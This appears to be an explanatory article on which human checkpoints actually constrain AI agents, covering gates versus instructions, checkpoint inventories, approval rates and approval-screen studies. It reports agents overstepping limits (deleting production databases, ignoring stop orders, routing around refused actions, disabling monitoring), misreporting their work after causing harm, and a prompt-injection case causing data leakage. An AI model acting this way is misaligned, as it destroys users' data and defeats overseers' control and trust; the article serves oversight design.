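# Which human checkpoints actually constrain an AI agent

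## What a human checkpoint is and when it constrains an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. A human checkpoint is a point at which a person can approve, refuse, change or halt what the agent does. Checkpoints are part of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and vendors build approval prompts into their agents. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

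*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. These few decisions then have to replace constant supervision, but some are formalities that do not change what the agent does.

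### Where a person can step in

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to cancel the software subscriptions that nobody has used since January. The agent can read the company's usage log, open the vendors' websites and send e-mail. One subscription shows no log-ins because no person opens it. A nightly program stores the company's backups there, and cancelling the subscription would erase them.

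The manager can prevent this before the agent starts, when setting the goal and its limits. The manager could put certain vendors off limits or require the agent to ask before deleting anything. Each of these is a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, forbid or require approval for a whole kind of action. The agent then draws up a plan, such as a list of fourteen subscriptions, which the manager can approve or amend. It opens the first vendor's website, fills in the cancellation form and, if configured to, waits for the manager to approve that single action. If software outside the agent blocks the cancellation until approval arrives, the checkpoint is a gate. Between approvals, the manager can watch the agent's log and interrupt. Once the agent finishes, the manager can review its report and perhaps reverse some cancellations. At any time, someone in IT can halt everything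 by revoking the agent's passwords or shutting down the machine it runs on.

A person can catch different problems at each of these positions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, gives a similar list and notes that the positions differ in information, delay and workload. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while a person who sees every command may miss the consequential one among hundreds. In the subscription example, the backup service is one of fourteen lines in the plan and shows zero log-ins, so it looks like the best subscription to cancel. The manager cannot see the harm in the plan but could see it on the vendor's cancellation page, which might warn that stored files will disappear. The final report arrives after the files have been erased. The review describes asking only after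 an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

Deployed systems tend to combine a few of these positions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds three common arrangements: approval before each consequential action, review after the action, and letting the agent run until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, triggers a halt. In the third arrangement, software selects what the person sees. If the software checks for the word "delete" and the vendor's button reads "close account", the manager never gets a request about the backups, however careful they are.

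### What it means to constrain an agent

A checkpoint constrains an agent when a person's refusals or changes make the outcome different from what it would have been if they had approved every request. If the manager approves all fourteen cancellations, the checkpoint adds a delay and a record, but the company still loses its backups. If the manager removes the backup service from the list, the checkpoint has constrained the agent.

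Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) express a related idea mathematically in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They treat the machine as a program that pauses at certain points to ask a person something, and they draw the tree of every path the program could take from there. A question is a "real query" only if the tree forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A question does not qualify if the program ignores the answer or reaches the same output whatever the answer is. Their example is a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or consult the driver throughout. They call the accept-or-reject version "trivial monitoring" because a halt with no output does not count as an outcome in their scheme, although they grant that stopping a machine is a crucial safety role. When the aim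 is to prevent harm, a halt clearly has to count, since erasing the backups and keeping them are different outcomes.

A checkpoint can pass the formal test without constraining the agent, because the test covers only what an answer could change, not what the answers do change. For example, a gate that would honour any refusal passes the test, but it constrains nothing if the person staffing it never refuses or amends anything.

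One way to learn what would happen if every request went through is to choose at random which requests get reviewed. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Intervene*, using a customer-support agent in a simulated shop. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, meaning a request to software, such as one to cancel an order, a virtual coin toss determined whether the call went to a reviewer or ran immediately. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. After each conversation, the researchers recorded whether the agent had completed the task correctly. Because the reviews were assigned at random, the difference in average success between reviewed and unreviewed calls measures the effect of the review, including its effect on everything the agent did afterwards.

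The effect of review depended on the type of action. With a small agent, GPT-5 nano, review raised the success rate for order cancellations and item changes, but the estimate for payment changes was too uncertain to rule out no effect. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data made almost no difference on average, but it helped when the agent was looking up account details. The reviewer was itself an AI model and the outcome measured was task success, so the results are weak evidence of how well a person would prevent harm. Still, with the same reviewer and agent, review can help with one type of request and make no measurable difference to another, so it is safer to judge a checkpoint separately for each type of action.

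### Three factors that multiply

For harmful actions in particular, a working formula is:

**share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach the checkpoint in time × catch rate × chance that a refusal holds**

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, counting only those that reach the reviewer. A refusal holds if the agent does not then cause the harmful effect, either with the refused command or with another it tries instead.

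Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. If 80% reach the reviewer in time, the reviewer refuses 50% of those, and 90% of the refusals hold, the checkpoint stops 36 actions (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36). The other 64 go ahead: 20 that didn't reach the reviewer in time, 40 that the reviewer approved, and 4 that happened despite a refusal. A checkpoint can therefore fail to stop almost two thirds of harmful actions even when none of the three values looks disastrous.

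The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If only one harmful action in ten reaches the reviewer, a flawless reviewer with perfect enforcement would stop 10 per cent of the harm, and better training or a better screen for the reviewer could not raise that figure. With the original values, the reviewer is the weak point. Raising the catch rate to 1 would lift the total from 0.36 to 0.72, whereas perfect enforcement would lift it only to 0.40. Each factor has to describe the same harmful actions, so a catch rate measured on obvious cases cannot be used in a calculation about subtle ones.

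Every one of these factors has failed in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents, including two in which the first factor was zero. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left. In the other, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. The catch rate was about 0.6 in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that one version of the permission prompts showed them. The last factor failed when a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent mass-deleting her e-mail and repeatedly told it to stop,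 with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages.

### Why the approval rate settles little

A checkpoint's approval rate, the share of requests that the reviewer approves, is the easiest figure to collect about it. A high rate cannot confirm that the checkpoint is a rubber stamp, though people may rightly suspect that it is one. At a rubber stamp, the reviewer approves harmful requests about as readily as harmless ones.

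If a reviewer receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses 300, the approval rate is 97 per cent. Three quite different kinds of reviewer could produce that rate.

| Where the 300 refusals fall | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every harmful request | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| At random | about 3 | about 297 | about 3% |
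| On harmless requests only | 0 | 300 | 0% |

A perfect reviewer would approve all 9,900 harmless requests, a rate of 99 per cent. When harm is rare, a reviewer who judges well and one who approves everything will therefore both have high approval rates. Edits make the rate even harder to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100 per cent even though the reviewer changes the outcome every time.

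Sending a reviewer more requests does not make a checkpoint more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second appears to have more oversight, but a malicious action is more likely to get past its tired reviewer.

A high approval rate can be mistaken for evidence that an agent is trustworthy. The handbook reports one practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve roughly 95 per cent of its requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. An agent with an inattentive reviewer would reach that cutoff quickly, and the organisation would then remove the checkpoint on the basis of approvals given with little attention.

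A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action or by refusing a harmless one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they warrant stepping in. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, illustrate this with skin photographs, where trying to catch more cancers typically means labelling more benign spots as cancer. A reviewer who refuses every action catches all the harmful ones but also stops the work, so the catch rate should be reported with the share of harmless actions refused. Even a small share adds up. If 1 per cent of harmless actions are wrongly flagged, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 false alarms, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates.

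### Checkpoints with other purposes

Stopping harm is only one reason to put a person in the process. Crootof and colleagues list nine, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing a process down, preserving jobs and having someone to hold liable. Several have nothing to do with accuracy. A checkpoint may also steer the work. If the manager keeps a design tool because a new colleague will need it in March, but lets the cancellation of the backup service go through, the checkpoint has constrained the agent and improved the outcome without stopping anything harmful.

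A checkpoint meant to assign responsibility can serve that purpose without changing the outcome. Because the manager clicked "approve", the company can hold the manager responsible for the lost backups, although the request showed only a vendor and a zero. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can be blamed when they had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

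One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, which Elish does not deny. But they had the power to intervene without the information to do it well, and the plant's designers and managers were largely responsible for that lack of information.

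From similar reasoning, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that if a person answers for an outcome they don't control, the organisation should either give them the missing authority, access, tools and time or move the responsibility to whoever already has them. The handbook adds that an approval gate only records assent if it cannot change execution.

### Four tests

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person reduces risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They rule out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing. Combined with the three factors, their conditions suggest four tests of a checkpoint:

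- A refusal must stop the action, by every route open to the agent and before the effect becomes irreversible.
- The harm must be visible in what the approver sees when deciding.
- The approver must judge independently of the machine, free of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking.
- The approver's attention must survive the number of requests that arrive.

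## Whether a refusal would stop the action

An organisation can apply the first of these tests before its agent has done anything. According to Wang and colleagues, what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how the deployment is configured as well as on the model, so the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. The organisation therefore has to check the settings behind every point where a person is supposed to have a say.

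### An inventory of checkpoints

A simple way to check whether a refusal would stop the action is to make a table with one row per checkpoint. Each row records what the person decides, whether the decision comes before the effect, what enforces it, what happens if nobody answers, and which other routes lead to the same effect. The effect is the loss the organisation wants to avoid, such as erased backups, rather than the agent's command. If a vendor keeps a closed account's files for a month, a decision made after the command can still prevent the loss.

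The subscription agent works in a browser signed in to the vendors' websites and can send e-mail from the office manager's address. The manager has told it to ask before deleting anything. IT has installed software that holds every cancellation form until the manager approves it. IT has also set the run to start at 5 p.m. unless the manager objects to the plan.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | Before the effect? | What enforces it | If nobody answers | Other routes to the effect |
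|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask before deleting | Whether each deletion goes ahead | Yes, if the agent asks | Nothing outside the agent | The agent may wait or carry on | Every tool the agent has |
| Plan | Which of 14 subscriptions to cancel | Yes | A timer that holds the run until 5 p.m. | The run starts | Cancelling something that is not on the plan |
| Cancellation form | Whether to cancel one subscription | Yes | Software that withholds the form | The form stays unsent | An e-mail asking the vendor to cancel |
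| Activity log | Whether to interrupt the run | Only for later cancellations | A stop button that ends the program | The agent carries on | Requests the vendors already have |
| Final report | Whether to reverse a cancellation | Only if the vendor keeps the files | The vendor's restoration policy | The cancellation stands | Does not apply: the account is already closed |
| Shutdown by IT | Whether the agent runs at all | Only for later cancellations | Revoked passwords and a stopped machine | The agent carries on | Requests the vendors already have |

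The plan is a weaker checkpoint than it looks because its timer treats silence as consent. If the manager is away at 5 p.m., the agent starts work on a list that nobody has read. The cancellation form is much stronger because software withholds it until someone approves it, so the subscription continues if nobody responds. As the last column shows, though, the agent can still e-mail a vendor without approval, and the vendor may close the account in response. IT could prevent this by holding messages to vendors as well, or by giving the agent no way to send any.

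A table can only list the routes that somebody has thought of, so a short trial is worthwhile. The manager could pick two subscriptions the company could do without, refuse one cancellation and leave the other request unanswered, then ask the vendors a day later whether both accounts are still open. The entry under "what enforces it" also needs checking, because enforcement that the agent can switch off or edit does not count as outside the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

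### Gates and instructions

The cancellation form is a gate and the request to ask first is an instruction, although a manager might describe both as "the agent needs my approval". A gate blocks an unapproved action no matter what the agent does. An instruction is text that the model reads with the rest of its task, and it works only if the model follows it. Instructions are worth giving because an agent that follows them attempts fewer harmful actions, but they can't enforce a refusal once the agent stops following them.

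*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on a computer, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow an instruction from its user. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model in 28, with some reports in both groups. Most of the material came from complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the counts show that both failures happen but not how often.

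An agent can lose an instruction because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the software around the model replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out "ask me first", the agent continues without that instruction, and the user sees no sign of the change.

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw would not stop deleting e-mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. The test had shown only that the agent would follow the instruction while it still had it.

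Yue was away from her computer, so she sent three orders to stop from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had to run to the machine to end the agent's processes. These two ways of stopping the agent belong in different rows of an inventory. A stop message sent through the chat is another instruction, and nothing outside the agent enforces it. Ending the process works because no program is left to issue the next command, but Yue could do that only at the computer. Her reaction speed would have mattered less if a gate had been in place, such as a login that let the agent read e-mail but not delete it. The agent's delete commands would then have failed even though the instruction was lost.

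Better models should narrow the gap in reliability between instructions and gates. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them following instructions for longer. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model still cannot follow an instruction that the surrounding software has removed. Even if models improve greatly, the user still relies on the agent to comply, which the checkpoint was supposed to make unnecessary.

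### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Repeating an instruction does not block an action either. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. During the freeze the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. By SaaStr's account, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

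A software team can enforce a freeze by having its release system reject changes. SaaStr found this "simply impossible" on Replit at the time, so the freeze existed only in messages to the agent. The agent also had direct access to live data, because the app used one database for both development and production, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. An inventory would have exposed both problems, because the row for the freeze would have been blank under "what enforces it" and the search for other routes would have found the shared database.

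The agent's own statements were unreliable. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work, but he recovered the data himself. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. That explanation isn't needed to understand why the freeze failed, and a language model can produce one like it whether or not it describes the cause. An organisation should therefore not fill in its inventory by asking the agent which actions are blocked or reversible.

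Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases was the more important change. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When the owner publishes a new version, the system flags database changes that could remove data, lets the owner try them on a copy, and applies them only after the owner approves, so it now in effect enforces Lemkin's instruction.

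An owner should record the gate's limits in the table. Replit's restriction covers the production database that Replit manages, but an app can use a different database that its owner has connected. The owner has to check separately whether the agent can write to that one. People can also turn on manual editing of the live data, which can cause the same loss without an agent. If someone removes the production database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days. After that the loss is permanent, so the inventory should list seven days as the limit for reversing a removal.

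### Permissions that an agent inherits

Approval rules often depend on whose account is used to make a change. A company may require a second person's approval for most engineers' changes but exempt a few senior engineers because it trusts their judgment. An agent working through an exempt engineer's account is exempt too.

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions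 of the people operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon denied that AI was to blame. In a public reply, it attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

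The two accounts differ over blame, but in both, the role had more power than it should have had, which is what matters for an inventory. Amazon is right that a person could have deleted the environment with the same role. But a role can be too broad for years without causing damage if the person using it would never think of deleting a live system to fix a fault. Once an agent uses the role, that person's caution no longer protects the system, and only the permissions limit what can happen.

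Kiro's default prompt would not have supplied the missing approval, because it asks the engineer running the agent and the approval was supposed to come from someone else. Amazon's statements also don't make clear whether the default was active that day. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as having "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, but according to the newspaper's account, there was no sign-off to bypass.

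Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. In March 2026, a run of failures on its retail website led Amazon to adjust its human checks again, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

The same problem exists on a smaller scale on personal computers, where a coding agent usually runs with all the privileges of the person who started it, even if its task concerns a single folder. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 reports in which an agent did damage or a researcher demonstrated an attack. In 42 per cent, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. An inventory should therefore list everything the agent's account can do, which is often far more than the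 task requires. Giving the agent a separate account with narrower permissions would shorten the list.

### Other routes to the same effect

Even with the right permissions in place, a gate may cover one tool while the agent has another that does the same job. Coding agents typically have built-in tools for reading and editing files, plus a shell that can run almost any program on the computer. The agent's maker can attach rules to the built-in tools, but those rules do not apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports, where the user or a rule had refused an action and the agent reached the same file another way. An agent can do this without intending to evade control, because trying a different method when one fails is normal problem-solving and part of what makes agents useful.

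Vendors have tried to control shell commands with filters that check each command against a list of patterns, and some of these filters have more than a hundred rules. The filters match a command's wording, but many differently worded commands have the same effect, and the same command can have different effects depending on where it runs. The study counts 52 reports in which this kind of filter failed. A sandbox limits effects by confining the agent to certain files, but the agent can still destroy anything inside it, and legitimate work often needs something outside it.

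The study's remedy is to require approval at the point where changes take effect. The researchers built a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, which holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user commits them. Until then, the original file stays in place whichever command the agent used to delete it. They tried the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less.

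Holding changes back also lets a person review finished work before any of it takes effect, so a refusal at the end can still stop every change. The manager in the subscription example, by contrast, reads the final report after the accounts have closed. Holding changes back works for files on one's own computer. It cannot recall an e-mail or a payment, and, as the researchers note, once someone has read a leaked password, that cannot be undone. About 17 per cent of the harmful operations in their reports were leaks of secrets. Actions that cannot be undone need a checkpoint before the agent takes them.

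### When nobody answers

Many agents run overnight or while their users are in meetings, so what the system does when nobody answers can matter more than what it does after a refusal. It may wait, refuse the action, or go ahead. Waiting and refusing both prevent the harm but stall work. If the system goes ahead, the checkpoint only gives the user a limited time to object.

When no rule covers an action, what happens depends on the agent's defaults. Zhong and colleagues compared how the built-in tools of six coding agents, in their default configuration, handle a request to change a file outside the project folder. Cursor allowed the change, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refused it. A company that switches products could therefore lose this check without anyone deciding to remove it.

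The permission experiment described earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, contains both kinds of default. Its author built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories and applies the user's rule for each one. The software asks the user if a rule is missing, or if the sorting fails or is too uncertain. But in the simplified version that participants used, actions outside its four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, ran automatically. Five of the 18 actions in the simulated day fell outside those categories, so participants using that version had no opportunity to refuse them.

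Some defaults are easy to miss because they apply to a question inside a larger approval. When someone publishes a Replit app in which a table or column has a new name, the publishing process includes a question about whether it was renamed. Unless the person confirms that it was, Replit treats the old table or column as removed and drops its data. Someone could approve the publication, overlook the question and lose the data. Each question's default is worth recording separately, and can be found by leaving the question unanswered on a test copy.

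An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. It answers before a person does, but the system still needs a default for when nobody answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a reviewer handles most actions in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the user is asleep, the work presumably stops until they wake up, which is safe but annoying for someone who expected it to be finished.

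### How users remove their own gates

This kind of annoyance leads people to switch gates off. Coding agents make this easy, usually by offering to remember an approval. A user who is tired of approving the same test command can write an allow-rule, a standing rule that lets every matching command run without approval. Narrow, well-chosen rules are sensible and can reduce excessive prompting, but many people write broad ones.

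According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users who ran Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent had a rule that allows any shell command. Another 43 per cent had allowed every command that starts a programming-language interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, so these rules in effect permit any code. The share of users with rules like these was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

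Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed the permission screen almost entirely. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24 per cent of active users did (0.48 × 49.5). On either reading, a large minority of users let the agent take most of the actions available to it without going through the permission screen.

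Other users skip the rules and turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines that held nothing of value, where bypassing the checks is reasonable. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for its automated reviewer, so it has a reason to stress the failings of manual approval. But the figures count settings and clicks in its own product, which it is well placed to count accurately.

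A sandbox may also fail to stop an action. In several products, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent's software asks the user whether to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this lead users to disable the sandbox altogether. Users can click past a soft block but cannot override a hard one, and Citigroup had both kinds when one of its traders mistyped an order in 2022. A block that binds an agent may not bind its user. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The agent cannot get permission for these within auto mode, but the user can leave that mode or run the command personally.

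An inventory based on a product's documentation will therefore list checkpoints that many users no longer have. It has to be based on the settings on the machines where the agents run, and somebody has to recheck those settings as rules accumulate. In auto mode, Anthropic's software automatically suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit any code, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. It restores those rules when the user switches to another mode.

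Allow-rules accounted for only a small part of the harm in the permission experiment. In the group that wrote its own rules, 148 overreaching actions went through. Of these, 15 ran automatically because a participant had allowed the whole category. The other 133 paused for approval, and participants approved them even though a refusal would have stopped them.

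## Whether the approver can see the harm in what is shown

Even when a refusal would stop the action, the approver needs a reason to refuse. They usually have to find it in a short description of the action, such as a command, a file name or a recipient. For example, the office manager saw the vendor's name and zero log-ins, which were accurate but gave no hint of the backups.

Approvers often look at only part of the description. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully and 34 per cent said they skim them. About 32 per cent look at the file named in the request and 25 per cent at the command or title. These habits work when the name reveals the harm, as in a request to delete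 a folder called "customer records", but not when the harm depends on what a command does when it runs, what the agent did earlier, or where the data came from.

### Commands and their effects

A coding agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step. A user who approves it allows whatever code that file contains, but the prompt shows none of that code. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with an ordinary request to build a project. If an attacker has tampered with a software package the project depends on, the build can read the user's secret login key, but the user sees only the usual build command.

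In a collection of 290 reports of agents misusing files, problems with user review contributed to the harm or weakness in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt with too little information to make an informed decision. Six reports belong to both groups. Clearer prompts could have helped directly in the 31, but most users in the other group saw no prompt. The researchers think that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to let agents act without asking, so better prompts might also reduce the number of those cases, though the reports cannot show by how much.

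Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for seeing the effect. In the reports that record how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases, made false statements about what had happened in 11 per cent, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built to hold back an agent's changes also gives the user something more useful to judge. If a build tries to read the login key, the filesystem prompts the user about that read, whatever command led to it. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files that the agent changed, deleted or renamed. This works because the filesystem handles every file operation and can record it, but it has no record of what happens on a vendor's website.

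### A permitted file and a permitted recipient

An accurate account of a single action's effect can still look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling a company's supplier invoices. Its user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". While reading the invoices, the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a vendor's note and copies individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

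The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An approver who checks the named file, as many practitioners do, learns nothing from it. Sending the file is forbidden because it contains the raw rows, and the user had said that only totals could leave. An agent that misunderstood the word "summary" could cause the same harm without any attacker.

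Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a person can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events or to the data behind it. A local violation is evident from the proposed action and its details, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Highlighting the recipient's name would help an approver catch that transfer, but not the invoices. Opening report.csv would help with those, if the approver thought to do it. In other cases even the file's contents would look harmless, for instance if a single total came from a ledger that the user had put off limits.

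To find such violations, software has to keep track of where each file came from. In the researchers' design, a recorder outside the agent logs every operation. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from the inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the recorded ancestry *L* of all of them:

*L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

For example, if the agent makes report.csv from an invoice file and a blank template, the ancestry of report.csv includes both files and everything used to make them, even if the agent later renames it. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts an input even if the agent copied nothing from it. But a genuine summary also has the raw rows in its ancestry, so a monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as which inputs it used. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation, or unknown if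 the record is incomplete.

### Four versions of an approval screen

The researchers tested whether showing this history helps people decide. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The first was a conventional prompt that briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but put the relevant ones together. In the invoice case, it stated just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting log entries and left the approver to decide whether the transfer broke the restriction.

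Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for 960 decisions in total. The scenarios involved e-mail and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
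| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organised evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Participants caught 45 per cent of the harmful requests with the conventional prompt and 76 per cent with the best screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which lowered unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third.

The effect of organising the same information is less certain. Unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of task. The 95 per cent interval for the adjusted estimate runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so organising the information may have had no effect. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the organised screen than with the log, but they still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt, which limits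 how many requests one person can review.

Better evidence also made people somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Out of 120 requests of each kind in the study, people using the best screen approved 37 fewer harmful requests and refused 7 more harmless ones than people using the conventional prompt. Harmful requests are much rarer in most real work. If 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful and the rates stayed the same, people using the best screen would stop about 31 more harmful actions and refuse about 580 more harmless ones. Those extra refusals may be acceptable for payments or confidential files but a nuisance for routine edits.

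The rates would probably change, since people who rarely see a harmful request may become less careful. Professional reviewers may also behave differently from volunteers working through a fixed set of scenarios for 20 minutes. The study is better evidence that missing information causes bad approvals than of the catch rate a company should expect.

Participants with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of harmful requests. They approved 7 of 40 local violations, where the problem was in the request itself, and 22 of 80 cumulative ones. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as participants with the log. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too compressed for such cases and that approvers may need to see the chain of files.

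### Where the evidence comes from

Everyone in the user study saw correct statements. In a real deployment, a monitor has to produce the statements, and they omit any violation it misses. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It did better on local violations (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80). When the researchers removed part of the event record, it flagged only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Many companies' tools would leave similar gaps, because an agent's work passes through services that do not share their records.

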